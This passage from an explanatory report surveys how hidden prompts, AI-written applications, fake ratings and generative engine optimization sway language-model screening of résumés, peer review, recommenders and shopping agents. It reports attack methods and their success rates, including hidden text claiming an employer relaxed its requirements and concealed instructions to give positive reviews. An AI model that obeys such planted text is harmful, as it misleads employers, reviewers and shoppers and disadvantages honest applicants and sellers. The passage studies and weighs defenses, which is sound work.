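|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
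| Stronger, mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weaker, mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates start in place 5.5 on average, so the average gain can be at most 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, either sentence therefore moved a candidate nearly to the top. With GPT-4o-mini, praise usually had little effect, but an instruction often worked.

In the mixed pools, a model that ranks by experience puts the weaker candidates eighth on average. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates occasionally outranked stronger ones. That seems to understate the effect of the instruction given to DeepSeek-V3.2, since a rise of 6.5 places from eighth puts a weaker candidate first or second, ahead of almost everyone with twice the experience.

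The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence, because one candidate can rise only if others fall. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had almost disappeared once eight of ten equal candidates added it. Even then, the practice can harm honest candidates. If nine of ten add the sentence, the tenth may drop from the middle of the list to the bottom, although the other nine gain only half a place on average. Baxi and colleagues did not measure these losses.

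The results are better evidence of how the effect works than of how large it is in practice. The experiments used one job, invented résumés, a single measure of quality and two models older than those employers can now buy. A real screening process may involve hundreds of applicants and apply a keyword filter before the model.

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models on more realistic material, 150 pairings of LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements. Each model graded the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the grade. Hidden keywords were usually the least effective, succeeding between 7% and 23% of the time in 10 of the 12 model set-ups. Invented work experience generally did better. The most effective attack in most set-ups was hidden text claiming that the employer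 had relaxed the requirements. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for keywords.

Newer models were not always safer. About 95% of attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded when it was set to do minimal reasoning before answering, but only about 20% succeeded when it was set to reason at length.

Most applicants in the hireEZ data had therefore chosen the method that worked least well on language models. Their choice may still make sense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields and match keywords, which would count skills listed in hidden text but discard stray commands. Mu and colleagues also gave the model text that still contained the web code used to hide the keywords, and a model could treat that code as a sign of cheating. Text extracted from a PDF does not contain this code.

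Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience in software and machine learning to grade 61 pairings. They unanimously rejected 19. The models accepted about 5% of those 19 without hidden text and 42% with it. Elsewhere, the people often disagreed with one another, and so did the models. On one set of 463 untampered pairings, one model accepted 80% and another 20%. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model could matter more than any text hidden in the file.

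### What the defenses cost honest applicants

An employer can tell a model to watch for cheating, but this makes it more likely to treat any applicant as a cheat. Mu and colleagues tested a line telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat. They also trained the model further on documents with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it learned to flag those instructions.

| Defense | Fall in attack success (percentage points) | Untampered applications accepted |
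|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% |
| Added line | 10.1 | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 15.4 | 35.9% |
| Both | 26.3 | 26.8% |

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them hide text. Using both defenses would stop about 26 of the 100 cheats, but it would also reject about 1,900 honest applicants whom the undefended model would have accepted. Some of them may have deserved rejection, since Mu and colleagues had no independent record of who was qualified, but that is still a very large number of honest people to reject in order to deal with a rare practice.

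Checking the file for concealed text harms honest applicants far less. Zhang and colleagues' layout detector wrongly flagged about 110 of 62,029 résumés, or 18 in every 10,000. The usual causes were decorative lettering, fragments of watermarks and oddly formatted headers. Even a correct flag does not prove that the applicant meant to cheat. Kingery reports that Tianlong Chen, one of the hireEZ researchers, said some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

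Some employers reject applicants who use hidden text. A recruiter at the software company Commercetools told *The New York Times*, whose article The Star republished, that she finds it almost every week and turns down every candidate who uses it. Her policy may keep out dishonest people, but it also excludes any good candidate who hid text because they expected software to overlook them.

The effect of hidden text on who gets hired is unknown. Neither Baxi and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues followed applicants to a hiring decision, and the hireEZ records don't include hiring decisions. Zhang and colleagues chose not to test attacks on working systems because doing so might have harmed applicants.

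Anecdotes differ on whether hidden prompts help applicants. A graduate told *The New York Times* that about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé led to one interview, while about 30 with hidden prompts led to six interviews and then a job. The difference is too large to be luck alone, but she sent the two sets to different employers at different times, and people are more likely to report the trick when it works. A British recruiter noticed another applicant's hidden prompt, and that applicant did not get the job. In People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, a human-resources director doubts that the tactic helps much, because recruiters often read applications in batches and stop once they have enough suitable people.

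### Hidden prompts in peer review

Scientific journals and conferences select papers by peer review, in which other researchers assess each submission. Some reviewers now give part of that work to a language model, whether or not the rules allow it. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions for such models in manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers.

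*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained only an instruction to give a positive review, three only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained instructions on which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin found no hidden prompts in four other archives, but searched only public manuscripts for known phrases, so would have missed new wording and any text that authors deleted after review.

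All 18 prompts favored the authors who planted them. Some people defended the prompts as traps for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, but Lin replies that a genuine trap would not help the author. It might, for example, tell the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving anyone's score.

It isn't clear that those prompts achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which a model reviewed two papers containing prompts of the kind found on arXiv. The model rated both highly, but it also did so without the prompts, and it still listed weaknesses when told not to. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Stronger attacks can work, though. Lin cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

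Conferences responded by banning hidden prompts. The organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, called them scientific misconduct even though reviewers were forbidden to use language models, and compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one (quoted in Willison, 2025). ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now lets the organizers reject all of an author's submissions over one hidden prompt, even if some co-authors did not know about it. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, treats a hidden prompt as collusion if it leads to a favorable machine-written review.

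ICML also hid text in every submission to its 2026 conference to catch reviewers who used language models against the rules. The invisible text instructed any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by chance. They put the probability of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. These reviewers had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The real number of violations was probably higher, because the method was publicly known for most of the review period and mainly catches people who paste in a model's answer unchanged.

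ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of merit, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the agreement. Unless these papers were much worse than the rest, some were good enough to accept, and the organizers gave them up to enforce the rule. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. A critic in the same article objected that conferences put too much blame on reviewers because they are the most visible point of failure.

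Authors can also raise the score a machine gives their paper without hiding any text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues kept the scientific evidence in papers the same but repeatedly revised the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The attack succeeded 75% of the time across three reviewer models and added an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Comparing the page with the extracted text cannot detect such revisions, because people and software read the same words.

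## What happens to selection when language models write the applications

A job applicant can ask a chatbot to revise an application until it fits the advertisement, without having to hide or invent anything. This still affects who gets chosen, because employers used to learn something from the effort behind a good letter.

### Why a letter has to cost something

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence argued that employers cannot observe ability but can observe what people do to get hired. An action signals ability if it is easier for able people than for others, so that only able people find it worth doing. Most later research applied this idea to education, but *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies it to job applications. A worker who suits a job can write a tailored letter fairly easily, while a less suitable worker struggles to write one as good. Judd Kessler, an economist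 at the Wharton School, writes in Knowledge at Wharton that a tailored letter also used to show interest, since few people would spend hours applying for a job they did not much want.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are able. The employer has time for ten interviews and gives them at random to people who sent a tailored letter. An interview is worth $50 to any applicant. Writing the letter takes $10 worth of an able applicant's time and $40 worth of anyone else's. If only the 20 able applicants write letters, each has a 50% chance of an interview, so a letter is worth $25. That is more than the $10 it costs an able applicant but less than the $40 it costs anyone else, so only able applicants write letters and all ten interviews go to them.

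Now suppose software reduces the time everyone spends on a letter by the same proportion. If it halves that time, a letter takes the other applicants $20 worth of time, and five of them start writing. With 25 letters competing for ten interviews, each letter is worth exactly $20, so nobody else writes one. The table continues the calculation.

| Cost to able applicants | Cost to others | Tailored letters | Able people interviewed (average) | Able people rejected (average) |
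|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $5 | $20 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| $2.50 | $10 | 50 | 4 | 16 |
| $1.25 | $5 | 100 | 2 | 18 |

In the last row, the employer does no better than if it had picked ten names at random from the whole pool. Able applicants still pay only a quarter of what the letter costs others, but $5 is too little to deter anyone. Everyone has to send a letter, because the employer ignores applicants who don't. Kessler calls the tailored letter "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator". Asking for better letters would not help, because the software can write those too.

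### Evidence from Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short tasks and workers apply with a brief written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the website gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who has used it.

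To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general matters such as relevant skills and clear English. The job-specific answers counted double, but counted as zero if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer. The total could range from 0 to 18. On a sample that people also scored, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

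Before ChatGPT, the average proposal scored 5.2. Proposals written with the website's tool averaged 11.9, close to the range in which workers had previously had by far the best chance of being hired.

Galdin and Silbert compared the effect of tailoring on hiring with the effect of a lower price. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring (a common measure of how widely scores are spread) helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $25.67. From late March 2024 onward, the equivalent price cut was only $14.85. By this estimate, employers paid 42% less for tailoring, though the paper's abstract could give the impression that they stopped paying for it altogether.

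Proposals' scores varied more than before, but they no longer helped to predict who would do good work. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the time a worker spent still predicted a good rating, but the score did not. Among proposals written with the website's tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Only workers who got the job were rated, so the ratings cannot show how well the rejected applicants would have done.

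### A simulated market without written signals

These figures do not show whether employers ended up with less able workers. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability and a lowest acceptable price, and chooses what to bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find that effort easier. The employer sees the bid, some facts about the worker such as reputation and country, and a proposal that reflects the effort imperfectly. The employer then hires whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

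The researchers inferred workers' abilities and costs by finding the values that would make their actual choices sensible. "Ability" in the model means whatever made effort worthwhile for workers and valuable to employers, and was not measured by a test of coding skill. By this definition, proposals were quite informative, with a correlation of 0.55 between a proposal's score and the worker's ability. Reputation and the other visible facts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, which limited how far they could lower their prices.

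Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market without written signals, keeping everything else unchanged. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without informative proposals, employers relied more on price, which favored weaker workers. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for able workers with high costs.

The finding that employers would hire 19% fewer of the best workers comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed this on the website. The simulation assumes that proposals have become useless, but employers still gave them some weight in 2024, so the real effect then was probably smaller. Language models have improved since, and may have made proposals even less useful. The result also depends on workers competing on price, because weaker applicants could not win a job with a fixed salary by charging less.

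In the simulation, employers hired weaker workers but paid lower prices, so their net benefit rose by less than 1%, while workers' net benefit fell by 4%. Employers in that position have little financial reason to look for the able people they have started to reject.

### What employers use instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website with a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in words between the proposal and the job post. They used 5.5 million applications from the eight months around the launch of the writing tool. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 51%, and the correlation between tailoring and a job offer fell by 79%. Workers used the tool for only 17% of proposals, though they probably used ChatGPT for some of the others. Since employers could not tell which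 proposals were written unaided, tailoring became a weaker signal for everyone.

The tool seems to have helped its users at first. Cui and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. The estimate is imprecise, and the effect faded after two months, as it would if employers were learning to discount polished proposals. Most users sent the draft with little or no editing. A worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer than usual on a draft, even though Galdin and Silbert found that such drafts had lower tailoring scores when workers spent longer on them. The edits may have added something that employers value but the score doesn't measure, or workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them.

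Field experiments by four researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands found less benefit for applicants (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, *Labor market signals*). Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which had less influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. This helps applicants who write their own letters only if recruiters can tell which letters those are. The experiments used ChatGPT 3.5, an early free version, according to a university news item, *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*. A newer model might also improve the parts that matter more to recruiters.

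On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on workers' track records. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and review scores rose by 5% after the launch. Galdin and Silbert's data cover a longer period and show a bigger change. A reputation one standard deviation better was worth as much to a worker as a price cut of $27.96 before ChatGPT and $46.24 by 2024.

This change makes it harder for newcomers to compete. By those estimates, a worker whose reputation was one standard deviation below average could once make up for it with a proposal 1.1 standard deviations above average. By 2024 the proposal would have needed to be 3.1 standard deviations above average, which is higher than the maximum score of 18. The only other way to compensate was to charge about $46 less, on jobs where the typical bid was $140.

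Newcomers also became less likely to have their applications read. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the website sorts them mainly by reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterward, so the share they considered fell by 14 percentage points.

Reviews are harder to fake than cover letters, but workers can earn them only after someone hires them. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on reviews instead of letters may favor established workers over newcomers. Able newcomers probably lose more than newcomers in general. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, hiring changed much more between levels of ability than between groups that differed in reputation and other visible characteristics.

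A recommendation can partly replace a track record. Kessler describes an experiment with Sara Heller in which they gave randomly chosen young workers a short letter from the supervisor of their summer job. The letter raised employment by 4.5% over the next year. It does not matter much whether the supervisor used a chatbot to write it, because the employer relies on the supervisor's willingness to vouch for the worker. But only people who have already had a supervisor can get such a letter. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests paying someone to do the first tenth of a job, which would be open to newcomers too.

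### When writing help makes good candidates easier to see

The numerical example assumed that software reduces the work of writing by the same proportion for everyone. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright let the help vary from person to person. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of effort, expertise, chance and a boost from AI. If experts and nonexperts get similar boosts, or nonexperts get somewhat larger ones, evaluators find it harder to tell them apart. If experts get much larger boosts, the gap between good and bad pitches widens and evaluators make fewer mistakes.

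The researchers also ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged how expert each writer was, and the researchers compared these judgments with the writers' known backgrounds. Overall, ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. But it made judgments of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, because experts gained more from it than nonexperts did. It may help experts who write poor English express what they know.

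An experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton also supports the case for writing help. They gave job seekers on a similar website a program that mostly corrected spelling and grammar. According to Cui and colleagues, the program improved their chances of being hired, and their employers were just as satisfied. If language errors were a reliable sign of poor work, some of those employers should have been disappointed. Ordinary screening had probably been rejecting some good workers because of their writing.

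The type of help may explain much of the difference between these results and the ones from Freelancer.com. Correcting grammar removes a fault that often has little to do with the job, but a program that writes the job-specific part of a proposal removes evidence that the worker has thought about the task. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com paid for the job-specific part, and Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that employers paid for general writing quality.

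Unanticipated good candidates could gain from either type. The woman who maintained radar and satellite links on merchant ships could ask a chatbot to describe her experience in terms that an employer of network engineers would recognize. But the chatbot could write an equally fluent description for someone with much less experience, so the employer would need another way to tell them apart.

### When a language model also reads the applications

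Several experiments suggest that LLM rankers favor machine-written text. Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) took 2,245 real résumés written before chatbots were widespread, removed the summary at the top of each, and had language models write a new one from the rest. Each model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the original. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other measures of writing quality, GPT-4o chose its own summary 91% of the time and the original 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points. For most of the other large models, the gap was between 67 and 79 points. The three models that the researchers checked against human judges chose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the original.

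Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. Five people each appeared twice, once with each kind of summary, and a model chose four of the ten résumés. Averaged over three models, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The researchers' chart plots differences in percentage points, so the relative advantage is probably larger than those figures.

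It is less clear that the models favored their own writing in particular. When Xu and colleagues compared machine-written summaries with one another, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's by 18 points. None of these preferences was statistically significant when the researchers used human judgments to measure quality.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in research on other tasks, such as mathematics and summarizing. A model that cannot solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing. The researchers replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured whether the first model favored it as often. After this check, only 51% of the examples from earlier work still showed a statistically significant preference for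 the model's own output. A general preference for machine-written prose would harm an applicant who writes unaided just as much as a model's preference for its own output.

Models that score applications favor cover letters written by certain models, but much less when they also have the candidate's CV. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates for each. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they were given only the letter, letters by the most favored model scored 0.45 points above the average, and letters by the least favored scored 0.53 below it. When they were also given the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12 points, and the strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22. By comparison, strong candidates scored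 about 2.25 points more than moderate ones on their CVs alone.

In the worst combination of writing models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of the tool they had used. The lowest-scoring letters came from small models that run free on an applicant's own computer, so people without a paid subscription would bear more of this loss. Language models wrote all the letters, so the experiment did not measure how much people lose by writing their own. The effect in Xu and colleagues' main test was much larger, partly because the models compared two short summaries of the same person and had little except style to judge by.

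Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the gap. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced it from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for LLaMA-3.3-70B and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced the gaps further, to between 23 and 30 points. This second result is less impressive than it looks, because adding two random votes would halve any such gap. A panel like this could be less biased but also worse at recognizing a good candidate.

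### Detectors and false accusations

Most recruiters in the Greenhouse survey thought they had probably rejected real applications because they mistook them for machine-written ones. AI-detection software does not solve the problem. Cui and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Weber-Wulff and co-authors, call current detectors "error-prone and unreliable". They could study AI use on Freelancer.com only because the website recorded who had clicked the button. It is not well established how often detectors flag job applicants who wrote every word themselves.

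Even a fairly accurate detector would flag many honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them with AI-written letters, and a detector catches 80% of those letters but also flags 5% of the letters people wrote themselves. It flags 160 letters correctly and 40 wrongly, so one accusation in five is false. If only 50 applicants had used AI, it would flag 40 letters correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of the accusations would be false. In either case, the employer would see only a list of flagged names and couldn't tell from it which accusations were false.

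A correct flag for AI writing is also weak evidence against a candidate. On Freelancer.com, 62% of workers with access to the writing tool tried it at least once. A rule against AI writing would also reject experts who write poor English. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT's help made these experts' ability easier to recognize.

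## How sellers and creators game recommender systems and AI shopping advice

Job applicants who game a screening system can usually change only their own applications, but sellers and creators can also invent customers whose ratings, reviews and clicks count toward the score. Now that AI assistants recommend products, many sellers also write their product descriptions to influence those recommendations.

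### How invented users raise a predicted rating

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a person will like an item. In the table, a film service is predicting how many stars out of five Maya would give Film X. The film's distributor created the three fake users in the last row, who all gave the same ratings.

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film X |
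|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Three fake users | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

One simple method adds up the differences between a user's ratings of films A to C and Maya's, then gives that user a weight of 1/(1 + total difference). Ben and Chloe each differ from Maya by one star, so each has a weight of 1/2. Dev differs by ten stars, for a weight of 1/11. Without the fake users, the weighted average of the ratings for Film X is 2.7 stars.

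Each fake user differs from Maya by two stars and has a weight of 1/3, so together the three count as much as Ben and Chloe. The prediction rises to 3.8. If the service was about to recommend a film with a predicted rating of 3.5, it would now recommend Film X instead. If a rival used the same profiles to give Film X one star each, the prediction would fall to 1.9.

The distributor doesn't need to know anything about Maya, because a fake profile that copies the typical pattern of ratings for popular films will resemble the profiles of many real users. Large services use more elaborate methods, but they still learn from what accounts do, so fake accounts can mislead them.

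Fake users have the most influence when an item has few honest ratings. If the service had 50 users like Ben and 50 like Chloe, the same three fake profiles would raise the prediction only from 2.50 to 2.55. New and obscure items are therefore the easiest to push. Fake enthusiasm for these items is also the hardest for a service to detect, because a good new film with a few devoted fans gets much the same pattern of ratings.

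### Fake reviews, bought streams and link spam

Amazon reported blocking more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. That figure excludes the fake reviews that got through, and some of the blocked reviews may have been honest. The economists Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through private Facebook groups. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. This suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting weak products rather than helping good ones get noticed.

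In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024. It covers reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including AI-written ones, and reviews by people who never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and buying fake followers or views to exaggerate a business's influence. A company that knowingly breaks the rule risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

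Creators can buy plays in the same way. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with fraudulently obtaining more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he had automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. He calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 streams a day, worth about $1.2 million a year. Streaming services generally divide a pool of royalties by each song's share of plays, so fake plays take money from other musicians.

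According to the indictment, Smith spread the plays over a huge number of songs so that none would stand out. A creator who wants to climb a chart has to concentrate plays on one song. This is easier to detect, although real fans who coordinate their listening can produce a similar spike in plays.

Link spam is the equivalent for search engines, which treat a link from one page to another as a kind of vote. A site owner can fake these votes by setting up hundreds of pages that link to their own site.

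### Where a seller's text enters AI shopping advice

AI assistants in online stores usually work in two stages, like other recommenders. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval step that produces a short list of products and a language model that then ranks them.

Retrieval compares the seller's text with the shopper's request, and the language model then reads that text alongside descriptions of rival products. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing one's own content so that an AI system mentions it or ranks it higher. Most GEO research studies the language model stage, but a persuasive description can't help a product that retrieval has already dropped.

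A small test in *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) shows how much the first stage, retrieval, can matter. Chu and Hou gave an assistant ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When the assistant read all ten descriptions, it always recommended the well-known brand. But the retrieval system, which did not take reputation into account, gave that brand an average rank of 8.5 out of ten. When it sent the assistant only five products, the assistant never recommended the well-known brand.

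Assistants that search the open web also read what other sites say about a product, so sellers put text there too. In a column in Mint, Christopher Mims describes how First Page Sage, a GEO firm, places a sentence praising its client on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. This practice closely resembles link spam. It did not work for one client that wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, because major news outlets had already reported the company's origins and the firm could not compete with them. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist quoted in the column, explains that a model is harder to influence on subjects it already has a lot of information about.

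Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

### How much optimization changes a ranking

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 GEO methods under the same conditions. The researchers used 83 lists of seven to ten items, most of them products, and made each of the 729 items the target in turn. A method could change only the target's description. An LLM ranker then ordered the list ten times, with the items shuffled each time, and the researchers compared the target's median rank before and after the change.

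Three of the methods use the ranking model's internal weights to compute a string of text that should raise the target's rank, so they work only on models whose weights are public. Two others ask a chatbot for a persuasive addition to the description. One of these asks only once, while the other tests its additions on the ranker, keeps the best and has the chatbot develop them further. The remaining ten rewrite the whole description in a particular style without using the ranker.

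To measure detection, Nimase and colleagues had another language model judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions. The table shows results for the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, with gains converted into places on a list of ten. The last column shows the average gain if the platform replaces every flagged edit with the original text.

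| Method | Average gain (places) | Moved to first place | Flagged by judge | Gain after flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings computed from the weights (three methods) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0% to 10% | 55% to 100% | 0 |
| Addition written once | 0.5 | 7% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Additions tried on the ranker, written by Llama | 1.6 | 24% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Additions tried on the ranker, written by Qwen | 1.6 | 22% | 22% | 1.2 |
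| Rewrite combining all styles | 1.1 | 22% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.9 | 15% | 76% | 0.2 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.7 | 9% | 10% | 0.7 |

The sellers with the most access to the model did worst. Outsiders can't see the instructions a platform gives its ranker, and a string computed for one set of instructions works badly with another. Ordinary persuasive prose works better across different instructions. Testing text on the live system helped most, though its lead over the best rewrite was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

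The order of the methods was similar on all four LLM rankers, but the size of their gains varied. The rewrite that combined all styles gained 3.4 times as much on Mistral-7B as on GPT-4o-mini. All four are small or fairly old models, so the gains may differ on the models shoppers use now.

As with detectors of AI-written letters, most accusations would be false if few sellers cheated. If 50 of a store's 1,000 products used the additions written by Qwen, the judge would flag 11 of those 50 and 57 of the 950 honest listings. The false-positive rate can be much higher on an unfamiliar catalog. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of the originals in four of their datasets, it flagged 43% of the originals in the fifth.

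### Why one study reports success 80% of the time

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. Their method, CORE, put the target product first 80.3% of the time on average across 15 product categories and four models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5, Claude-4 and Grok-3). The closest figure from Nimase and colleagues is 32%, the share of targets in first place after their most effective method.

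Much of the difference probably comes from how closely CORE fits its text to the test. It adds a draft to the product's description and submits the whole list to the model, then revises and resubmits until the model's order is similar enough to the desired one. The text therefore suits one request and one set of rivals in one order. A real seller doesn't know what the next shopper will ask or which rivals retrieval will find. In the tests by Nimase and colleagues, the text had to work across ten shuffled orders.

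Jin and colleagues always targeted the last product on the retrieved list. The models mostly kept the order in which they received the products, so without CORE these targets never reached the top five. Starting from last place makes the improvement look as large as possible, although it doesn't make first place easier to reach.

CORE also did better than several earlier methods in the same study, but the comparison favored it. The researchers generated the other methods' text with Llama-3.1-8B and then tried it on the four test models, whereas CORE's best versions used feedback from the model being tested. One of those versions produces text that resembles a customer's account of buying the product, which would be a fake review on a real store.

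Even the details of the test can change the result several-fold. Nimase and colleagues scored text produced by one method, StealthRank, with both its own evaluation script and theirs. On a scale where moving from last to first counts as 1, the average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 with theirs. The scripts formatted the prompt, listed the products and worded the request differently, and only the second averaged over shuffled product orders. The researchers did not test these differences separately, and they compared scripts for only one method. Still, a fivefold change with identical text means gains from different studies are not comparable.

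Jin and colleagues found that, without any optimization, a product placed last in retrieval had no chance of reaching the top five, however well it suited the shopper. This may be their most worrying result for honest sellers.

### What shopping agents respond to

Some AI agents choose a product and buy it without showing the shopper a list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents in a mock store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to isolate the effect of each. The table shows how such changes would affect a product that the agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

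| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Sellers can use these effects to decide where to spend their money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses similar effects as the price increase that each cue can offset. When an agent responds this strongly to a tenth of a star, sellers have a strong reason to buy fake reviews.

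A product's position also strongly affected whether the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 tended to choose from the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

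Allouah and colleagues then let one seller respond. A second model saw the store page and each product's share of sales, and rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent. They instructed it not to invent features. A single edit raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the combinations of product category and agent, however, the edit had no statistically significant effect. In the rest, it added between 9 and 24 points, and these cases account for most of the average gain.

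Agents that negotiate with sellers may also favor whichever seller responds first. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which businesses send proposals to customers' agents. Every model tested strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. A business could therefore win sales by answering faster, without offering a better product or a lower price.

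### When optimization backfires

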